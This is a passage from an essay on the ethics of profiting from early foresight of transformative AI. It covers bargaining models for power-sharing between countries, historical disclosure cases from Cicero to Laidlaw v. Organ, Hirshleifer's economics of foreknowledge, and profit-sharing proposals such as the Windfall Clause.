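The average result of the gamble is also about 5,000 units, so the deal might seem to offer nothing. But the essay assumes that each country cares about multiples, so that going from 10 units to 100 matters as much as going from 100 to 1,000. Economists call this logarithmic utility. The utility of 10,000 units is then log₁₀(10,000) = 4, and the utility of 1 unit is log₁₀(1) = 0. The gamble has an expected utility of:

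0.5 × 4 + 0.5 × 0 = 2

A guaranteed 100 units would also have a utility of 2, so the gamble is worth only 100 units to each country. The even split offers fifty times as much. Since both countries would accept any guaranteed amount above 100, they have 9,800 units left to bargain over.

If one country pulls ahead, it will demand more. When its chance of winning is p, its gamble is worth 10^(4p) units, and the other country's is worth 10^(4(1 − p)):

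| Stronger country's chance of winning | Least it would accept | Least the weaker one would accept | Units left to bargain over | Would the stronger one accept 5,000? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 | Yes |
| 80% | 1,585 | 6.3 | 8,409 | Yes |
| 90% | 3,981 | 2.5 | 6,016 | Yes |
| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 3,688 | No |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 879 | No |

The stronger country accepts an even split only while its gamble is worth 5,000 units or less, which holds up to a chance of about 92%. Above that, some deal would still benefit both countries, but it would have to favour the stronger one. At 99%, the stronger country would insist on at least 91% of everything.

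Waiting reduces what the two countries can expect to gain, even if the news might favour either side. Suppose the stronger country's chance is 80% today and is equally likely to be 70% or 90% next year. The amount left to bargain over would be 9,353 units at 70% and 6,016 at 90%. The average is 7,685, compared with 8,409 today.

Forethought also thinks everyone else would benefit, because a world with two great powers would contain more than one set of values, and people could compare them. This partly addresses Soares's worry about a single group determining the future. But a deal that divides all future resources between two countries leaves out the rest of the world, whose citizens might prefer a third arrangement.

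The 92% limit depends heavily on the assumption about utility. If the countries' utility rose with the square root of their resources, they would mind risk less. The gamble would then be worth about 2,550 units at even odds, and the stronger country would refuse an even split if its chance of winning were above about 70%. If the countries cared only about the average amount of resources they would end up with, whichever was ahead would never want an even split. A leader who wants to rule the world may be closer to this last case.

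The countries must also roughly agree on the odds. If each privately thinks it has a 95% chance of winning, each will demand at least 6,310 units, and 10,000 are not enough to satisfy both. The swap of shares for bonds, by contrast, attracted both sides only because they disagreed.

Private citizens could make deals too. In one of Forethought's examples, Annie and Bob will each have 100 units if AI makes the world very rich and 10 if it doesn't, with equal probability. Annie doesn't mind risk, but Bob does. He promises her 30 units if the world gets rich, and she promises him 8 if it doesn't. Her average rises from 55 to 66, and the lowest guaranteed amount he would accept in place of his gamble rises from about 32 to 35.5. People might also make deals that depend on the answer to a moral question and let a future AI that both sides trust decide the answer.

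### Enforcement, haste and unequal understanding

Enforcing the deal between countries would be the hardest part. No court or police force has authority over the United States and China, and a country about to gain a decisive advantage has little to fear from sanctions. Forethought suggests that the two could grow at the same pace and watch each other closely, so that neither could get far ahead by cheating once. They could also sign shorter agreements and renegotiate, or jointly build AI systems that would punish whichever side broke the terms. But a country might develop the decisive technology in secret, a renegotiation would favour whichever country had become stronger, and few leaders would trust an untested AI system with the power to punish them.

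Existing agreements are far more modest. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a White House accord on AI safety that six American companies signed in September 2026. Its commitments are voluntary.

Courts could enforce only some private deals. Two people can deposit money they already have with a third party, but they may be unable to pledge a fortune that does not yet exist, because common-law courts generally won't enforce a promise of income from a contract that nobody has made.

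A deeper objection is that people would be deciding before they were ready. They might later see that their reasoning had been bad from the start, which is different from losing a reasonable bet. Someone might sell a claim to future wealth because she can't imagine using it, then discover uses for it that she cares about a great deal. Societies stop children from signing long-term contracts for similar reasons, and most adults may be just as unready to judge the value of a share in a star.

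Some people would also understand the stakes much better than others, as insiders did when Russia gave its citizens privatisation vouchers in the 1990s. This objection matters most for early foreseers, because they would have the advantage. Forethought's case assumes that both sides are uncertain in the same way, much as the veil of ignorance assumes that nobody knows their own position. If one side secretly knows more, it can exploit the other. Suppose the weaker country learns that its rival has a 95% chance of winning, while the rival still thinks the odds are even. The weaker country can hurry to sign an even split that its rival would refuse if it knew the real odds.

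Forethought proposes several safeguards. People might have to pass a test showing they understand a deal before they sign it. Courts or an impartial AI could cancel deals that were clearly unwise given what people knew at the time. A cap could stop anyone from staking more than, say, 10% of their future claim. The law could also restrict what people do with the resources they win, for instance by forbidding them to build weapons.

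The cap seems the most dependable of these, since it limits the damage without requiring anyone to judge another person's wisdom. A test would shut out some people who had good reasons to sign, and would give whoever wrote it a lot of power. A judge who can cancel deals would have to distinguish people who reasoned badly from people who were unlucky, and the losers will always claim to have reasoned badly. Forethought concludes that allowing a few of the most promising deals, with safeguards, would be better than allowing none. It is most enthusiastic about deals to share power between countries, although it considers them the hardest to bring about.

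None of these safeguards exists yet for deals about AI, so such deals depend heavily on the honesty of the person proposing them. Before the engineer offers to buy a share of the pharmacist's future income, he should tell her what he expects and why, as far as his promise of confidentiality allows. If he can't tell her the facts that make the offer attractive to him, he shouldn't make it.

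## Handling the advantage that early knowledge brings

If the engineer buys a share of the pharmacist's future income without telling her what he expects, he profits from her ignorance. Philosophers were arguing about a similar case more than two thousand years ago. The objection from distributive justice to advantages like the engineer's is that some people have an unfair chance of knowing early, that they keep too much of what the knowledge earns, and that the burdens of acting on it fall on the wrong people.

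### A merchant with news

Cicero's *De Officiis*, a book on moral duties from 44 BC, describes an honest merchant who brings grain from Alexandria to Rhodes during a famine, when food there is extremely expensive. On the way he has seen other grain ships heading for Rhodes. If he tells the Rhodians, the price will fall. Cicero asks whether the merchant may say nothing and sell at the current price.

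Two Stoic philosophers gave opposite answers. Antipater thought that a seller should tell the buyer everything he knows. He argued that nature binds people together, so the merchant shares the community's interest and shouldn't hide from hungry people that relief is close. Diogenes of Babylon, who had taught Antipater, replied that keeping quiet is different from concealing. He thought the merchant must not lie and must declare any defects that the law requires him to, but need not tell buyers everything that would be useful to them. The merchant doesn't explain the nature of the gods to them either, which would be more useful to them than cheap wheat. Diogenes added that if human fellowship abolished private property, people would have to give their goods away instead of selling them.

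The comparison with the gods fails because the merchant makes no money from his customers' ignorance of theology. Cicero decides against him on this ground, holding that silence becomes concealment when people try, for their own profit, to keep others from learning something those others have an interest in knowing.

He supports this with a Roman court case. The augurs, priests who watched the sky for omens, ordered a man named Claudius to pull down the parts of his house that blocked their view. Claudius sold the house without mentioning the order, and the judge made him pay for the buyer's loss. Claudius had hidden something that was about to happen to the house, not a defect in it, as the merchant did with the price of grain. Cicero admits that the law can't cover every silence of this kind.

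Aquinas's *Whether the seller is bound to state the defects*, from the thirteenth century, comes to a different conclusion. A defect makes goods worth less now than they appear to be, whereas the merchant's wheat will lose value only when the other ships arrive. The merchant therefore commits no injustice by selling at the price buyers offer him. Telling them about the ships, or lowering his price, would be "exceedingly virtuous", but he doesn't owe it to them. Aquinas also thinks that people must give advice when they are the only ones who can help, but he does not apply this to the merchant, though it might seem to cover one who alone knows about the ships.

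Some historical background makes Diogenes look less heartless. *The Stoics and Economic Rationality* (Čelkytė, 2024) explains that poverty often drove ancient sea traders into a very dangerous job. They also usually sold to local dealers, so if the merchant had accepted less, the dealers might have kept the difference and hungry families might have paid no less.

People who foresee transformative AI early have weaker evidence than the merchant, who has seen the ships. If he had only guessed from the season that ships were probably coming, he would be hiding much less by saying nothing, and he would mislead people by announcing that relief was certain. But if the engineer trusts his forecast enough to risk his own money on it, he should mention it to the person he is trading with.

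### News of peace in New Orleans

In February 1815 Hector Organ was bargaining with a firm of New Orleans merchants over 111 large barrels of tobacco. War with Britain had cut off exports and kept the price low. During the night, three men brought word from the British fleet that negotiators had signed a peace treaty. The brother of one of them told Organ, who called on the firm soon after sunrise. A partner asked him whether there was any news that might raise the price. Organ kept quiet and bought the tobacco for $7,544.69. A handbill announced the peace that same morning, and the price rose by 30% to 50%, or about $2,300 to $3,800 on Organ's purchase. The firm took the tobacco back by force, and Organ sued.

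In *Laidlaw v. Organ* (1817), Chief Justice John Marshall held for the U.S. Supreme Court that a buyer need not tell the seller outside news that affects the price if both have equal means of getting it. But neither may say or do anything to deceive the other. The Court therefore overturned the judgment in favour of Organ, the buyer, and sent the case back for a jury to decide whether he had deceived the seller. Even Organ's lawyer, Francis Scott Key, argued that morality can require more than courts enforce.

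A note in the report of the case translates the French jurist Robert-Joseph Pothier's discussion of the merchant at Rhodes. Pothier gives the usual defence, that the profit rewards the merchant for arriving first and for the risks of the voyage. He still finds it hard to excuse a seller who charges 100 livres for a cask of grain knowing it will be worth 20 in two days.

In 1978 the legal scholar Anthony Kronman defended silence on more practical grounds. *Taking Information Seriously* (Craswell, 2006) summarises his argument that an oil company would have less reason to carry out expensive surveys if it had to tell landowners the results. Kronman distinguished information that people seek at a cost from information they come across by chance. A duty to disclose chance discoveries does little harm, because people will keep making them even if they have to share them.

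By this test Organ had a weak case for keeping quiet, since he got the news only because he knew the right person. The engineer's case is weak too. His employer pays him to work on the new model, and he would know what it can do even if he could never trade on that knowledge. An investor who has spent a year estimating how much electricity data centres will need has a much stronger case.

Craswell also describes a reply by Kim Scheppele, for whom the duty to disclose depends on what the other party had reason to suspect. People must reveal a "deep secret", which the other party had no reason to think about. If the other party knows there is a risk, people must reveal only what they learned through some special advantage. Transformative AI was a deep secret to most people in 2015, but it no longer is to anyone who follows the news. On Scheppele's view, the engineer would have to disclose his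 inside information but not what he read in the newspapers. Craswell points out that this line is hard to apply. The pharmacist, for example, may have heard that AI threatens some jobs without suspecting that anyone expects it to threaten hers within three years.

### Who gets to know early

Courts ask what one party to a sale owes the other, but part of the unfairness arises before anyone makes an offer. In *Justice in the Distribution of Knowledge* (2017), the philosophers Faik Kurtulmus and Gürol Irzik argue that people need knowledge to plan their lives and take part in public decisions. Schools, universities, the media and other institutions largely determine who can get it. Kurtulmus and Irzik consider it unjust for these institutions to systematically deny some people the chance to learn what they need to know, just as it would be unjust to keep those people poor.

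Fair access to early knowledge about AI requires that people have a real opportunity to learn it, but everyone need not know the same things. A night-shift cleaner can read AI forecasts online, but this is a poor opportunity for someone with little free time and nobody to ask which forecasters have been right before. Most people have no opportunity to learn the results that AI companies keep secret.

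On this account, the main responsibility lies with institutions, and the pharmacist has done nothing wrong by reading more than her neighbours. Governments could make companies publish their test results, and public broadcasters could explain the range of forecasts. The account has a limit, because a disputed forecast is not yet knowledge. A school that taught pupils that AGI will arrive in 2029 would be passing on a guess, but it could reasonably teach them the evidence and why informed people disagree about it.

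### Getting richer without producing more

Even if everybody had a fair chance of knowing early, the gains might still be undeserved. Hirshleifer (1971), in *The Private and Social Value of Information*, distinguishes foreknowledge from discovery. A law of physics stays hidden until somebody discovers it, whereas foreknowledge is early knowledge of something everyone will learn anyway, such as next year's weather or, if it comes, transformative AI.

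Hirshleifer's own numbers fit a village in which each farmer will harvest 200 sacks of corn if next year's weather is good and 80 if it is bad. The farmers can trade claims on the harvest. A claim to one sack if the weather is good costs 0.3 of a sack today, and a claim to one sack if it is bad costs 0.5. One farmer secretly learns that the weather will be good. She sells her claims to 80 bad-weather sacks, which she knows are worthless, and buys good-weather claims with the proceeds:

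80 × 0.5 = 40 sacks of today's corn, which buy 40 / 0.3 ≈ 133 good-weather sacks

The farmer who hears the news first ends up with 333 sacks instead of 200. The extra 133 come from her neighbours' harvests, because the village grows no more corn than before. If all the farmers had heard the news together, nobody would have bought the worthless claims and each would have had 200. The village as a whole should therefore pay nothing for the news.

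The news becomes useful once people can change what they produce. Suppose each farmer can also plant one sack today and harvest 2.5 extra sacks next year, but must choose between a crop that grows only in good weather and one that grows only in bad. At current prices the bad-weather crop is worth 2.5 × 0.5 = 1.25 sacks and the other only 0.75, so everyone plants for bad weather. The farmer who knows the weather will be good does the same, because she can sell that crop in advance to neighbours who don't know. If she told them, they would all plant the good-weather crop, and a village of 100 farmers would harvest 250 more sacks. But she gains about 137 sacks by keeping the secret, and only 2.5 by sharing it from the start.

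An investor who foresees transformative AI has a reason to warn everyone that it is coming once she has bought chip makers' shares. Hirshleifer observes that people who have already placed their bets gain from publicity, because their holdings rise in price once others believe the information. The investor's warning can benefit the public if her forecast is sound, but she would have the same reason to spread a false one.

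Reliable news that arrives before people have insured themselves can also destroy their chance to do so. Suppose one farm yields 100 sacks in a wet year and 20 in a dry one, and the farm next door does the opposite. If the two farmers agree to share their harvests equally, each gets 60 sacks either way. But if a reliable forecast comes before they agree, the lucky farmer will refuse, and one will end up with 100 sacks and the other with 20. Economists call this the Hirshleifer effect. Similarly, if everyone knew for certain that AI was about to replace translators, no insurer would cover a translator against losing her income. An uncertain forecast does less damage, because someone who faces a 31% risk can still insure against it, which is a reason to tell people early, while the forecast is still uncertain.

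Defenders of speculation reply that trading spreads information by itself. When a fund buys chip makers' shares, the price goes up, the companies can raise money for factories more cheaply, and other investors notice that somebody expects more demand. Hirshleifer accepts that this leads to some useful adjustment. But a price reveals very little of what the trader knows, so the sister could watch a chip maker's shares rise for a year without learning anything about the future of translation.

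### What foresight about AI has earned

After publishing *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund of the same name to invest in companies that would benefit from AI. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reports that the fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter of 2026 but was still up 88.5% for the year to September. These figures imply that $100 invested in January had grown to about $539 by the end of June and fallen to about $189 by the end of September, while $100 invested at the beginning of July had fallen to $35.

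Borrowing increased both the gains and the losses. An investor who adds $200 of borrowed money to $100 of savings and buys $300 of shares loses everything if the shares fall by a third, even if they triple the year after. When AI shares fell suddenly in July, banks demanded more cash and the fund nearly collapsed. It sold a large part of its listed shares to Citadel, another investment firm. Beren (2026) warns in *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* that the public filing behind that figure omits as much as it shows, so the cut may not mean that the fund has given up on AI. Forced sales also weaken the argument that trading informs others, because the fund sold to meet its lenders' demands, regardless of its managers' views on AI.

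Chip makers' shares fell again in October, and 24/7 Wall St. reported in December that the PHLX index of those shares had lost a quarter of its value in two months. During that fall, the AI Futures Project was moving its forecast dates earlier. A person can be right about AI and still lose money, because the share price may already include the good news or because other companies may earn the profits.

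People who foresee transformative AI early take a risk when they try to profit from it, which weakens the complaint that they make easy money. Part of what they earn is a reward for bearing that risk. But if their advantage is unfair, it is still unfair when they fail to profit from it.

AI company employees have often done better with less risk, because they receive shares as part of their pay. In October 2025, current and former OpenAI staff sold about $6.6 billion in shares at a $500 billion valuation. People who joined early usually joined a company that might have failed, and they did work that others wanted, so their shares are easier to defend than profits from a secret.

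Bets on prediction markets are the hardest to defend. On these sites people buy contracts that pay $1 if something happens, such as the release of a new model by a certain date. An employee who knows the date can buy 10,000 contracts at 20 cents each and make $8,000 from people who don't. Early in 2026 *WIRED* reported that OpenAI had fired an employee for using confidential information on such markets. Hardly anyone can do anything useful with knowing that a model will come out on Thursday instead of Friday, so these bets are close to the first version of the farmers' village, in which trading only moves corn from one person to another.

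### Owning something without knowing its value

Perhaps everyone could receive a share of the gains in advance, for instance as stock in AI companies. Russia tried something similar from 1992, when its government gave each of about 148 million citizens a voucher exchangeable for shares in state companies. Most had never owned a share, and prices were rising so fast that many needed cash at once. Large numbers sold their vouchers in the street or handed them to investment funds, many of which later disappeared with the money.

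At roughly $20 each, the vouchers were worth about $3 billion in total. They covered around 30% of the companies the government was selling, so their price implied that those companies, including huge oil and gas producers, were worth some $10 billion altogether. In 2008 the gas company Gazprom alone was briefly worth more than $300 billion. The people who bought vouchers cheaply and kept their shares included factory managers and traders who understood what they were getting.

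The buyers took a real risk, because a new government could have cancelled the programme. And someone who sells a voucher to feed a family has not necessarily made a mistake. But the government had given everyone an equal share on paper, and within a few years a small group owned much of it. A country that gave its citizens shares in AI companies could run into the same problem, with early foreseers as the buyers. It could delay sales for some years, or keep the shares in a public fund and pay people a yearly dividend. Either would protect people who don't yet know what they own, but would also stop some who urgently need the money from selling.

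### Disclosure, donation and profit-sharing

People who foresee transformative AI early owe at least honesty to those they trade with. An engineer can tell a pharmacist what he expects before they make a private deal, but on a stock exchange he doesn't know who is selling to him. The closest he can come there is to publish his forecast and disclose what he owns. Securities law usually forbids him to trade on confidential facts.

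He could also pay a fair price. Cicero tells of Quintus Scaevola, who thought a farm was worth more than the owner was asking and paid 100,000 sesterces extra. According to Cicero, people agreed that this was honest but not that it was wise. If everyone had to do this, no one would have a reason to look for undervalued farms, so the rule makes more sense for dealings with people who are poor or badly informed.

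Dario Amodei wrote in January 2026 that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80% of their wealth. People who make such a pledge should apply it to money they have received rather than to unrealized gains. Someone who had put $100 into Aschenbrenner's fund in January and promised to give away half of its gain as of the end of June would have owed about $219, more than the whole investment was worth by the end of September.

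Profit-sharing can bind companies as well as individuals. In 2020 Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, a promise by an AI company to give away part of its profits if they ever become extraordinarily large. They measured profits against the output of the whole world, and one of their illustrative schedules works like income tax. If world output is $120 trillion a year, the rates are:

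| Yearly profit | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to $120 billion | 0% |
| From $120 billion to $1.2 trillion | 1% |
| From $1.2 trillion to $12 trillion | 20% |
| Above $12 trillion | 50% |

A company that earned $2 trillion would give away about $171 billion, or 8.5% of its profits. The promise is cheap to make now because such profits are unlikely. If a company thinks it has a 1% chance of earning that much in a given year, the promise reduces its expected profit for the year by only about $1.7 billion.

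A company rich enough to owe the money might also be powerful enough to refuse to pay it. The threshold is a more ordinary problem, because AI could put many translators out of work while each AI company was still earning less than $120 billion a year, and the translators would then receive nothing under the clause. The clause is better suited to sharing a fortune than to helping people through the change, because that help would need to come from taxes or insurance that start much earlier.

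### Does everyone have a claim?

Donations and voluntary clauses let the winners decide whether to share. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone in the world is entitled to a material benefit from technologies that transform society. They compare obstetric forceps with the three-point seat belt. The Chamberlens, a family of London barber-surgeons, invented the forceps in the early 1600s and kept them secret for more than three generations, while women and babies died in difficult births elsewhere. In 1959 Volvo let every manufacturer use its new seat belt for free.

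Gabriel and Kasirzadeh give five arguments, each of which faces a serious objection. The first appeals to human rights. If a technology is the only way, or the best practical way, to give people the food, medicine and schooling they have a right to, those people have a claim on the technology. But this claim ends once their basic needs are met, so it can't justify a share of anything beyond them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept this, although they expect the standard of a decent life to rise as technology improves.

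The next argument is that people should do something extremely good when it requires little sacrifice. Critics can object that advanced AI is very expensive to build. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that the cost is small compared with what the world would gain. Their answer is plausible for a rich company, but as a general rule it would be as demanding as Singer's stronger principle.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh's third argument concerns the luck of birth. A child in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before the age of five as a child in a high-income country. This is unfair, and sharing technology would reduce the unfairness. Rawls makes a related point about undeserved talents. But many people who agree that such luck is unfair deny that it gives anyone a duty to correct it. They think such duties arise only between people who have wronged one another or who share institutions.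 Gabriel and Kasirzadeh mostly maintain their position despite this objection and rely on their other arguments for support.

The fourth argument is that AI grew out of centuries of shared knowledge and still depends on public universities, other people's writing and the work of miners around the world, so those who contributed should get something back. But some people, such as young children and the inhabitants of remote islands, seem to have contributed nothing. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that nobody can trace every contribution, so it is best to include everyone. This is a sensible way to run a scheme, but it doesn't show that the islanders are owed anything.

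Finally, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh argue that the rules of world trade and finance are unjust to poor countries, and that people who benefit from those rules should help remedy the injustice. An AI company could answer that governments made the rules and should change them. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh hold that when governments fail, the responsibility passes to others who can help. That might get help to people sooner, but it would also let companies choose whom to help.

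The arguments are stronger together because they have different gaps. They rule out only an exclusive right to the benefits, so inventors could still receive more than other people. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh direct them at those who control a technology, including its investors, so the arguments cover the engineer's employer and perhaps a large fund. They hardly apply to a pharmacist who made a little money from a correct guess, and she would owe what anyone owes after good luck.

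### Who should pay for the warning

A fund manager can profit from foresight without warning anyone, while an employee who warns the public may lose a career. If other people are to share the employee's losses, those who have profited from early knowledge are the best placed to pay, since they have the money and made it from the same knowledge that gives them special obligations.

Many people will not do their share. If 100 early foreseers need to put in a total of 1,000 hours to explain the evidence to schools and local councils, a fair share is 10 hours each. If 60 of them do nothing and the other 40 work only their fair share, 600 hours of work remain undone. To finish the work, the 40 would have to put in 25 hours each. Philosophers disagree about whether they must, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh side with those who think there can be a duty to do the work that others leave undone. Fifteen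 extra hours is not much to ask when the matter is serious. But if 99 of the 100 refused, the last person would face 1,000 hours, and a limit on how much anyone must sacrifice should apply long before that. Those who refused would still be at fault, and the others could fairly ask them for money later.

Assigning the duty to foreseers may also make them more powerful. If a government told them to prepare the country for AI, they would need budgets, access to ministers and perhaps access to companies' secrets. People who already have unusual knowledge would then gain unusual influence, and they might be less willing to give it up if they sincerely believed they were only doing their duty. Donations can have a similar effect. If Anthropic's founders give away 80% of their wealth to causes they have chosen, a few early foreseers will decide which preparations for AI get money.

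The advantage that early knowledge brings is a reason to keep the foreseer's duty narrow. If only one family can see the dam, it should warn the village when the wall cracks, but the whole village should decide whether to repair the dam or move. A foreseer can supply evidence and money and let other people choose the projects, such as a panel of citizens chosen by lot. The panel might spend some of the money on things the donor considers useless, but it would include people whose jobs are at risk, who may know better than the donor what help they need.
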